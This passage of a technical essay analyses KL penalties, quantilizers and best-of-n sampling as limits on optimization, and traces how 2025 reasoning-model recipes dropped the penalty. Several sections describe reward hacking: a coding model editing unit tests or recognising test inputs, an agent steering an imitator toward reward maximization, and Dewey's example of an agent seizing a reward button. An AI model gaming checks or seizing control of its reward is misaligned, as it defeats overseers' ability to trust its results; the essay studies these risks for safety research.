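$$x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} \le 4.6$$

This has no closed-form solution, but we can approximate one by trying values of $x$. At $x = 0.38$, the first term is $0.38 \times \ln 380{,}000$, or about 4.88, and the second is $0.62 \times \ln 0.62$, or about −0.30. The total is 4.59, just inside the budget, so the policy can produce the harmful output about 38% of the time. A policy that always produces the harmful output has a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, so a KL budget above that doesn't limit how often the output appears.

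The same calculation for other quantilizers shows how the gap behaves:

| Limit set to permit | Ratio cap | Chi-squared budget | KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantilizer | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1% quantilizer | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.1% quantilizer | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |

These figures are all worst cases, as is the quantilizer's 0.01%, so they can be compared as guarantees. Training would reach 38% only if the reward favored the harmful output strongly enough for that output to use up the whole KL budget. A KL budget would have to be about 0.0004 nats to guarantee 0.01% by itself. A policy that close to the reference can't change the probability of any event by more than about 1.3 percentage points, so there would be little point in training it.

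KL divergence is so permissive because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and making an output ten times more likely adds only 2.3 to that logarithm. KL divergence is still much more cautious than some alternatives, such as a limit on total variation distance, which measures absolute differences in probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

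### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, another common way to get higher-scoring outputs, is closer to a quantilizer. It draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. An output $y$ can be kept only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Best-of-$n$ therefore multiplies an output's probability by at most $n$, regardless of the reward model. Best-of-100 has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer, so an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy is kept at most 0.01% of the time.

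Its KL divergence follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let $u$ be the share of the reference distribution that scores lower than a given output. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the probability ratio at that rank. The average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

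This is exact if no outputs tie and no single output has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and the proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) use it as one.

For $n = 100$, the formula gives 3.6 nats. A KL divergence of that size would by itself allow the probability of the harmful output to reach 31%, but best-of-n can't raise it above 0.01%. If a developer reports only the divergence, readers can't tell how much protection there is, because two policies with the same divergence can have very different worst cases.

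A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as simpler than a real quantilizer and almost as good. The main difference is that best-of-n has no sharp cutoff. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, so best-of-n gets slightly less reward than the quantilizer for the same cap. A developer could get an exact quantilizer by estimating the 99th-percentile score from samples and then drawing until an output beats it.

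The cap limits rare harms much better than common ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-n with an imperfect reward model on grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5% at 512 samples. The quantilizer bound allows this drop because it only keeps the probability of a wrong answer within 512 times its probability under the reference policy. Wrong answers are already common under that policy, so the bound doesn't limit them.

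### Whether a pretrained model is a safe starting point

Every bound so far is relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference policy often does harm, a bound set at a small multiple of that harm still allows a lot of it. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues called this the main problem with quantilizers. They needed a distribution that is safe to sample from, yet good enough that a random action from its top 1% would probably solve the task, and they didn't know how to define one.

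A pretrained language model is an obvious candidate for a quantilizer's base distribution. It predicts what people write, so its outputs should resemble things people do, and they are often useful. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that anyone who trusts such a model's predictions could build a quantilizer now, though probably not a competitive one. Another points out that the training text includes a lot of fiction, which skews the model's predictions of what people would do. This seems like a serious problem for quantilizers, because their safety depends on the probabilities of very unusual acts.

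Cohen and colleagues have a more general objection. A model trained to imitate trusted people only predicts what they would do, so a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people. Suppose they would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a 0.5% chance. The divergence of the people's policy from the model is only 0.005 nats, so the model is an excellent predictor. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people's policy, because it sometimes takes the action they never would.

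Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such program and any event that has never happened before, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts near-perfect reward maximization. The second program is longer because it also has to recognize the event, specify the reward and search for good actions. If it is $\Delta$ bits longer, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. No evidence so far can have reduced this ratio, because the two programs have always made the same predictions.

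Once the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns reward maximization a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can switch to it completely with a total KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.7\Delta$ nats, no matter how long it goes on maximizing. Improving the imitator with more data hardly helps, because the remaining unprecedented events become only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

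Quantilizers are vulnerable to this too, because the same argument shows that the reward-maximizing policy's probability ratio is at most $2^{\Delta}$, and any looser ratio cap would permit that policy. With a tighter cap, the quantilizer still has an advantage. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the imitator's share would be about one in a million, and the earlier figures of 0.01% for a 1% quantilizer and 38% for the matching KL budget would apply. A real $\Delta$ would be larger, because 20 bits is too few to encode a search algorithm. But a KL budget for an agent's whole lifetime would also be much larger than 4.6 nats.

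No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it according to how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. The untuned Mixtral model played the student and also served as the reference policy. They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but it either prevented learning or became irrelevant once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They then designed a network whose total KL divergence from the reference policy could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

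With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, and repeated neutral scores added up to a good total. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the reference model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the untuned model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

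A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from actual human behavior than from the model of human behavior. Longer conversations didn't reduce the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

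This evidence is modest because it comes from seven training runs on one artificial task, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. The observed failure, a silent teacher, is also far from catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the failure in the theorem, and that they didn't confirm the theorem's step that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. They did show that an agent can steer a real model into a simple pattern with a small initial penalty and then stay there with almost no further penalty.

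They also propose a fix, a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of those hypotheses is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the trusted people are to take an action, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the people. The same reasoning would apply to a ratio cap. But nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator.

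### Sequences of decisions

A quantilizer's bound applies to one decision. MIRI noted from the beginning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the probability ratios multiply across steps. If an agent samples from the top 1% at each of three steps, a particular sequence of three actions can become $100^3$, or a million, times more likely than under the base distribution.

Suppose a theft requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the trusted distribution. A person following that distribution would commit the theft about once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, sampling from the top 1% of actions, could commit it every time. A KL budget of 4.6 nats per step has the same problem, because three steps allow a total of 13.8 nats, which is enough to make the theft certain.

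If each step adds its own harm, and that harm doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier, the expected total is still at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilization to tasks with many steps, relies on this kind of independence assumption. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* gives stock trading as an example of what can go wrong without it. Each day's trades may look acceptable, while correlations between the days multiply the loss.

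An agent could avoid the problem by quantilizing once, over complete plans, so that a 1% cap would cover the whole plan. This happens naturally for a chatbot, since best-of-n usually compares entire replies. A coding agent would have to carry out or simulate about 100 full attempts at a task to pick one. Choosing among partial outputs takes less compute, but the bound loosens with every choice. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, the KL bound for a system that selects its text block by block is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. The corresponding ratio cap is $n$ raised to the number of blocks.

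### Rewards with extreme errors

The harmful output in the earlier example used much of the KL budget, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can exploit some reward errors while using almost none of it. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces outputs with very large errors.

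How much reward a policy can gain from errors at a given KL divergence depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so an error above one million has probability $10^{-12}$. If a policy raises this probability to $10^{-5}$, its average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about $10^{-5} \times \ln 10^7$, or 0.00016 nats. The policy can gain the same reward with arbitrarily little divergence by using larger errors. With an exponential tail, where errors exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of an error above one million to $10^{-5}$ would require about 10 nats.

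Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference policy. The formula for the KL optimum also fails, because $Z$ becomes infinite.

A ratio cap rules out this manipulation because it multiplies the probability of the extreme outputs by ten million. But heavy tails also make a quantilizer less useful. Kwa and colleagues analyze a policy that samples from the reference and accepts only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of utility and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then as the threshold rises, the average utility of the accepted outputs falls back to that of the reference policy, because nearly all of them passed the threshold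 through large errors in their reward. The bound on harm still holds for any fixed $q$, but making a quantilizer very selective adds risk without benefit.

Current rewards may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text and text from a small chatbot, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These 2024 tests of two models are weak evidence about later ones, and the reassuring theorems assume that errors are independent of utility, which is probably false. Bounded rewards, including pass-or-fail verifiable rewards, avoid this problem entirely.

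A chi-squared penalty is a possible compromise between a KL penalty and a ratio cap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. Such a model learns from outputs that the reference policy produced, so its scores become less reliable as a new policy moves away from them. They show that chi-squared divergence measures how far its accuracy carries over. (They define the divergence with a factor of one half, so the budget of 99 above would be 49.5 in their units.)

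Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization, replacing $\ln\rho$ with $\rho + \ln\rho$, which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. At the optimum, the ratio $\rho$ can grow only roughly in proportion to $R_{\max}/\beta$, whereas it can grow exponentially under a KL penalty alone. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-million output rises to about nine in a million, compared with 2.2% under the KL penalty alone.

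Huang and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, their method does about as well as any policy the data cover adequately. They measure coverage by the average of $\rho$, which is $1/q$ for a quantilizer, so the data needed to match a quantilizer grow in proportion to $1/q$, which is 100 for a 1% quantilizer. Methods that use only KL regularization may need data that cover every policy they could learn. Still, a chi-squared penalty sets no fixed cap on $\rho$, and a reward with a heavy enough tail would defeat it too.

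### The objection that KL training has its own optimality theorem

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks the important part of Taylor's work was her optimality theorem, not the idea of staying near a safe policy, but adds that reinforcement learning with a KL constraint satisfies a similar criterion. Among all policies with a given KL divergence from the reference, $\pi^*$ has the highest expected reward. On this view, the worked example only evaluates one method by the other's criterion.

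The objection is right that the KL optimum is optimal at something, and it is possible to say exactly what. Suppose the designers know more about the hidden cost than its average. They also know a limit $K$ on its exponential average, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{c}] \le K$. The worst-case expected cost of a policy is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln K$$

by a standard result in probability theory, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For designers who know this, limiting KL divergence is the same as limiting the worst case, and $\pi^*$ earns the most reward within that limit. A quantilizer would give up reward to protect against cost functions that they have already ruled out.

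This assumption is strong, though, because it requires harms to become exponentially rarer as they get worse. If the average harm under the reference policy is at most 1, a harm of size 20 can have a probability of up to 5%. If the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{harm}}$ is at most 1, that probability can be at most $e^{-19}$, or about six in a billion. This may be reasonable for a chatbot's padding or flattery, where the worst output is only somewhat worse than a typical bad one. It is much harder to justify for an agent that could make rare but enormous mistakes, which mild optimization was meant to contain.

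The same commenter also notes that existing algorithms such as proximal policy optimization have trouble reaching the best available tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, so even the theorem that does apply describes an ideal version of what developers run. Best-of-n avoids this gap because its ratio cap comes from the sampling procedure itself and holds however badly the reward model was trained.

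## KL penalties in practice: origin, purpose and removal

Citations trace the KL penalty to control theory. The researchers who introduced it to language models gave several reasons for it, and in 2025 many developers of reasoning models decided those reasons no longer applied.

### From control theory to InstructGPT

In KL control, a branch of control theory, an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Emanuel Todorov published one of the early papers in 2007, eight years before MIRI announced the quantilizer. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) cites that work and applies it to neural networks that have already learned to generate sequences from data.

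In their main experiment, they trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They froze one copy as the prior policy and trained another by reinforcement learning to follow rules of composition, such as staying in key. Before this second stage, 63% of the network's notes were part of an excessively repeated run, and afterwards almost none were. When the second stage rewarded only the rules, the network lost what it had learned from the songs, and its notes ended up about as probable under the frozen copy as random ones.

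Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve what the network had learned from data and to keep its output varied. They also distrusted hand-written rewards, a concern closer to the reasoning behind mild optimization, but they didn't rely on the penalty to solve that problem. When they turned to generating drug-like molecules, they saw that a network could earn reward by repeatedly proposing the one-letter molecule "N", or by proposing long chains of carbon, so they changed the reward.

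Jaques and other colleagues extended the method from *Sequence Tutor* (2017) to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The KL penalty kept the dialogue agent's sentences plausible as its language became more cheerful and polite.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI state in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that they follow both papers. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarize texts and to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style. The penalty was meant to keep the outputs varied and the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In the story tasks, raters judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

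Runs with the same penalty strength sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to hit a target:

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

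Suppose the target is 10 nats, as it was for the cheerful stories. If the policy has drifted to 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy is only 5 nats away, $\beta$ falls by 2%, so training pushes the policy further from the original model even if its stories are already good enough. That is hard to reconcile with mild optimization. The target is also loose, since a 10-nat limit alone would let an output's probability rise from one in a million to about 76%.

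An accident during the project shows that keeping a model close to natural language can give little protection against harmful output. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still favored natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low scores, so the model learned to write only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. If only the reward had been reversed, they would have expected gibberish, but the penalty kept the text fluent.

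Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the penalty for summaries of Reddit posts, with $\beta$ at 0.05 in their main runs. They used it to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained policies at a range of penalty strengths against an earlier reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as the penalty weakened further, people liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

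Two years later, InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, also used the penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a penalty at each token for departing from the supervised fine-tuned model, and gives overoptimization of the reward model as the reason. The explanation no longer mentioned fluency. A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the penalty as typical and gives much the same reason, that a policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

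Neither *Sequence Tutor* nor the papers by Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. cite quantilizers. Two later papers also credit the penalty to other work. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits the 2019 dialogue paper with the idea of regularizing towards a copy of the initial model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites two AI safety papers from 2016 for the term "reward hacking", but cites reinforcement learning papers from 2015 and 2019 for the penalty itself.

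Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both OpenAI papers and had also written about AI safety in 2016, so they could easily have known MIRI's work without citing it. But the OpenAI teams name a different source for the penalty, and the method they took from that source is older than the quantilizer. The claim that the penalty came from quantilizers would need support from a document or a participant's recollection to be plausible.

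The forum commenter who called the penalty accidental quantilization said that developers added it because outputs degenerated and seldom thought about safety. The explanation about degenerating outputs fits the GPT-2 experiments well. The claim about safety is too strong, because both OpenAI teams also wanted to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model would score incorrectly. That aim is close to the original hope for mild optimization.

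### A test of the penalty in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

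They expressed the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two simple curves fitted the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a penalty. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how fast overoptimization reduces that improvement. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

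The best stopping point is where the derivative of the gold score is zero. With best-of-$n$, this peak is at $d = a/2b$, and the score falls back to its starting value at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and the gain disappears at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

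The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning runs with KL penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. But at any given distance from that point, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold score. They compare the effect to early stopping, in which a developer ends training before quality starts to fall.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their design also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. Still, in the same year as InstructGPT, researchers at the company that made the penalty standard had found a setting in which it provided no benefit beyond what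 stopping training at the right time could achieve.

Gao and colleagues' paper is the one in this history that cites Taylor's quantilizers. They cite the work in their related work section, among approaches to reducing overoptimization in general, and don't connect it with the KL penalty.

### Early stopping and mild optimization

The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues lists early stopping as "ad-hoc mild optimization". If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, it is a crude form of mild optimization by MIRI's classification, even if it does not resemble a quantilizer. This is the best argument for counting the penalty as an adoption of mild optimization, and it holds even though KL divergence puts no useful cap on rare outputs.

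A mild optimizer should stop when it has done well enough, but a KL penalty only trades off reward against distance from the starting model and has no threshold for "well enough". If a model's summaries are already satisfactory at 2 nats, but the penalty balances the reward at 10, training will continue to 10. A developer who watches human ratings and ends the run at the right moment comes closer to the 2016 idea, but in that case the developer's judgment limits the optimization, not the penalty.

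Early stopping also differs from MIRI's 2016 proposal because it limits how far training changes a model, while MIRI was worried about how hard the finished system tries. The distinction hardly matters when a chatbot writes a single reply, because writing the reply is all the system does. But a coding agent that came from a short, heavily penalized training run may still spend the whole night looking for a way to make a test pass. The penalty makes such persistence less likely only if the reference policy seldom persists.

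### What happens when the reference policy moves

Many developers train in stages, and some use the latest model as the new reference at each stage. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, penalizes KL divergence from the previous iteration's policy instead of the initial policy.

The formula for the KL optimum shows how much this matters. After one stage of complete training, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the reference for a second stage with the same reward, the result has another factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. After $k$ stages,

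$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Training for $k$ stages with a penalty of strength $\beta$, and resetting the reference policy to the current policy between stages, produces the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of strength $\beta/k$. For example, ten stages with resets are equivalent to one stage with a tenth of the penalty.

In the running example about the president in 2006, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the first stage raises the probability of the padded answer from 30% to 47%. Five stages raise it to 82%, and ten raise it to 97%. Each stage after the first moves the policy at most 0.03 nats from its current reference. A developer who looked only at the latest penalty would see almost no drift, even though the model had lost nearly all its short answers.

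The total can also grow faster than the number of stages. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so they assume that the distances $d$ add up across stages. Five stages of 4 nats each, with a distance of 2 per stage, would then have a total distance of 10, or 100 nats.

Resets can still improve quality if each stage brings new evidence. Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings makes its scores accurate around the new policy, so there is less reason to stay near the old one. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ such iterations raises the final gold score by $b\,d\ln k$, up to some limit on $k$. The *Off-Policy Corrected* method also retrains its reward model at every iteration. Tuning $\beta$ for ordinary training with a fixed reward model improved the results,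 but not enough to match this method.

In theory, pass-or-fail rewards avoid the drift. Each stage multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the passing outputs keep the proportions they had under the original reference policy, however often the reference changes. Real training is noisier and may happen to favor one way of passing over another. A fixed reference would pull the policy back, but a reset makes the imbalance part of the reference.

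### Recipes for reasoning models

Most public evidence about current practice comes from developers who release their models' weights and describe their training. Reports from 2025 are especially informative because that was when many teams began training models to reason at length with verifiable rewards. They usually used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version of GRPO includes a KL penalty.

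DAPO, a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty. According to its report, reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model's behavior without moving it far, but a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral's *Magistral* argues on more practical grounds that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that the benefit did not justify keeping a second copy of the model in memory to compute it.

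*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a corrected algorithm called Dr. GRPO, gives the most principled reason for dropping the KL penalty. A learned reward model becomes unreliable when the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but a rule that compares an answer with the known solution does not have this problem. When rewards come from such a rule, dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve the results.

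The Skywork-OR1 team compared training with and without the KL penalty. In a later stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference and performance stopped improving, so the team trained the released models without it. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the penalty for Olmo 3, and reports that this allowed less restricted updates without destabilizing training or causing overoptimization.

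Other teams kept the KL penalty in a looser form. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a $\beta$ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, to balance exploration against stability. NVIDIA's *ProRL* also combines a penalty with resets. It argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning, and that a model that already reasons coherently benefits from the added stability and variety. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics.

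| Recipe | KL penalty | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Long reasoning requires a large move from the initial model |
| Dr. GRPO | None | A rule-based check stays accurate as the policy moves; saves memory |
| Skywork-OR1 | None | The penalty held back later stages of training |
| Magistral | None | The policy diverges anyway; the reference copy is costly |
| Olmo 3 | None | Freer updates, with no instability observed |
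| DeepSeek-R1 | $\beta = 0.001$, reference reset every 400 steps | Balance between exploration and stability |
| ProRL | Yes, with periodic resets | Stability and varied outputs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes, with a strength that depends on the subject | Subjects differ; mathematics may need little or none |

None of the three recipes that keep the penalty uses both a fixed reference model and a fixed penalty strength. All eight recipes mainly concern reasoning, though, and a developer may still use an ordinary penalty when training the same model on human preferences.

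Newer work continues the trend toward longer training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a process that its developers call a "hill-climbing machine", built to sustain improvement over many thousands of reinforcement learning steps. This process is hard to describe as optimization that stops when the result is good enough. The developers train three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, and then combine them. A limit on each specialist's drift wouldn't automatically apply to the combined model.

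OpenAI's description of InstructGPT shows that the company used a KL penalty in 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish documents about the safety and abilities of their current models, but these don't state the training objective, the reference policy or the value of $\beta$. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the companies use the penalty to train their flagship models, or at which stages.

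### What verifiable rewards changed

The argument for dropping the KL penalty in Dr. GRPO follows from the purpose that Stiennon and colleagues gave for it in 2020. If the penalty is meant to keep outputs where the reward model is reliable, then it isn't needed when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. It is also less necessary for keeping text fluent, because a model that writes gibberish will rarely reach a correct answer.

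Liu and colleagues' argument has a gap, because a unit test reliably reports whether code passed, not whether the code is good. A model that edits the test, or writes code that recognizes the test's inputs, gets full reward, and the test is equally wrong whether the policy is near the reference or far from it. Reward hacking therefore remains a problem even when the check is reliable in their sense. That reliability removes only the kind that exploits a reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data.

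Removing even a tiny penalty also changes which policies are optimal. Without one, a policy that always rigs the test earns the same reward as a policy that always solves the problem. Any positive $\beta$ favors whichever the reference policy does more often. With pass-or-fail rewards, a small penalty gives the same result as a quantilizer. Developers have therefore tended to drop the penalty in the one setting where its optimum has the quantilizer's cap.

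### Whether other parts of training still limit drift

Defenders of the newer recipes can reply that the KL penalty was only one of several limits on how far training moves the model. Proximal policy optimization and GRPO both clip the probability ratio between the new policy and a recent one. They also train on the model's own outputs, so they mostly strengthen what it already does.

There is good evidence that these features slow the drift. Gao and colleagues note that proximal policy optimization implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent policy, which makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that training on a model's own outputs tends to produce models with a small KL divergence from the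 original, and that these models forget less than models fine-tuned on examples.

Clipping slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can drift in total. A common clip setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. If the clip worked perfectly and the reward favored the same rare token every time, that token's probability could still grow by a factor of a million in 76 rounds, and reasoning models train for thousands. The DAPO recipe loosens the upper clip to 28%, because the tighter setting stopped unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. At 28%, the same growth would take 56 rounds.

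Training on the model's own outputs protects against tricks so rare that the model never tries them. But a run of 2,000 steps with 512 answers per step produces about a million answers, so a model that rigs a test once in 100,000 attempts will do so about ten times. Each success makes the next one more likely, and clipping does not distinguish a rigged pass from a legitimate one.

The reply is right that, on average, a model trained without a KL penalty may well stay closer to its starting point than one might fear. But it fails as a defence of mild optimization, because neither brake refers to a fixed trusted policy or becomes stronger as the total drift grows. Mistral removed the penalty because the policy moved far from its starting point regardless.

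### Satisficing under its own name

Some recent research does use the old vocabulary. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) proposes "satisficing alignment", which steers a trained model at inference time, as it generates text, without retraining it. The method maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to stay above a threshold. A response that meets the harmlessness threshold gets no credit for exceeding it.

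Unlike a KL penalty, this method sets a standard of "good enough", but only for the secondary goals. It still maximizes the main score, so a flaw in that score could still cause harm at extreme values. It also depends on accurate threshold scores. A developer could set a threshold for helpfulness as well and accept the first response that passes, though customers might notice the difference from a competitor's model. Methods of this kind remain confined to research papers, and no leading developer has announced using one in a released model.

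### The answers for the KL penalty

The claim of mild optimization and the stronger claim of quantilization get different answers.

| Question | As mild optimization | As quantilization |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | No known descent; the penalty came from KL control | The same |
| Mechanism | Partly: it can act like early stopping, but has no standard of "good enough" | No, except at the optimum for pass-or-fail rewards with a small $\beta$ |
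| Guarantee | No: early stopping comes with no bound on harm | No general cap on rare outputs, and resets weaken the limit further |
| Purpose | Partly the same: avoiding a reward model's errors, along with fluency and variety | The same, but no sign that developers wanted a cap on rare harms |

The KL penalty is therefore a case of convergence on a weak, ad hoc form of mild optimization, which reached a commercial language model in 2022. An adoption record can count it as that, but not as quantilization, because the two mechanisms differ.

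Several developers removed the KL penalty, and the reasons they published were that it slowed learning or used too much memory. Removing it broke no commitment, because they had never adopted it as a limit on how strongly a system should optimize.

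## Reward modelling compared with value learning

Unlike the KL penalty, reward models have a documented link to the alignment proposals of the 2010s. Alignment researchers helped bring them into deep reinforcement learning with a 2017 paper that related its method to a formal version of value learning. It is harder to say how much of value learning carried over into reward modelling.

### What a value learner was supposed to be

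In 2011 Daniel Dewey defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximize a utility function they don't have at the start. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. He argued that ordinary reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is the reward itself, which doesn't match what people want. For instance, if the reward depends on a person pressing a button, a capable agent has a reason to take control of the button.

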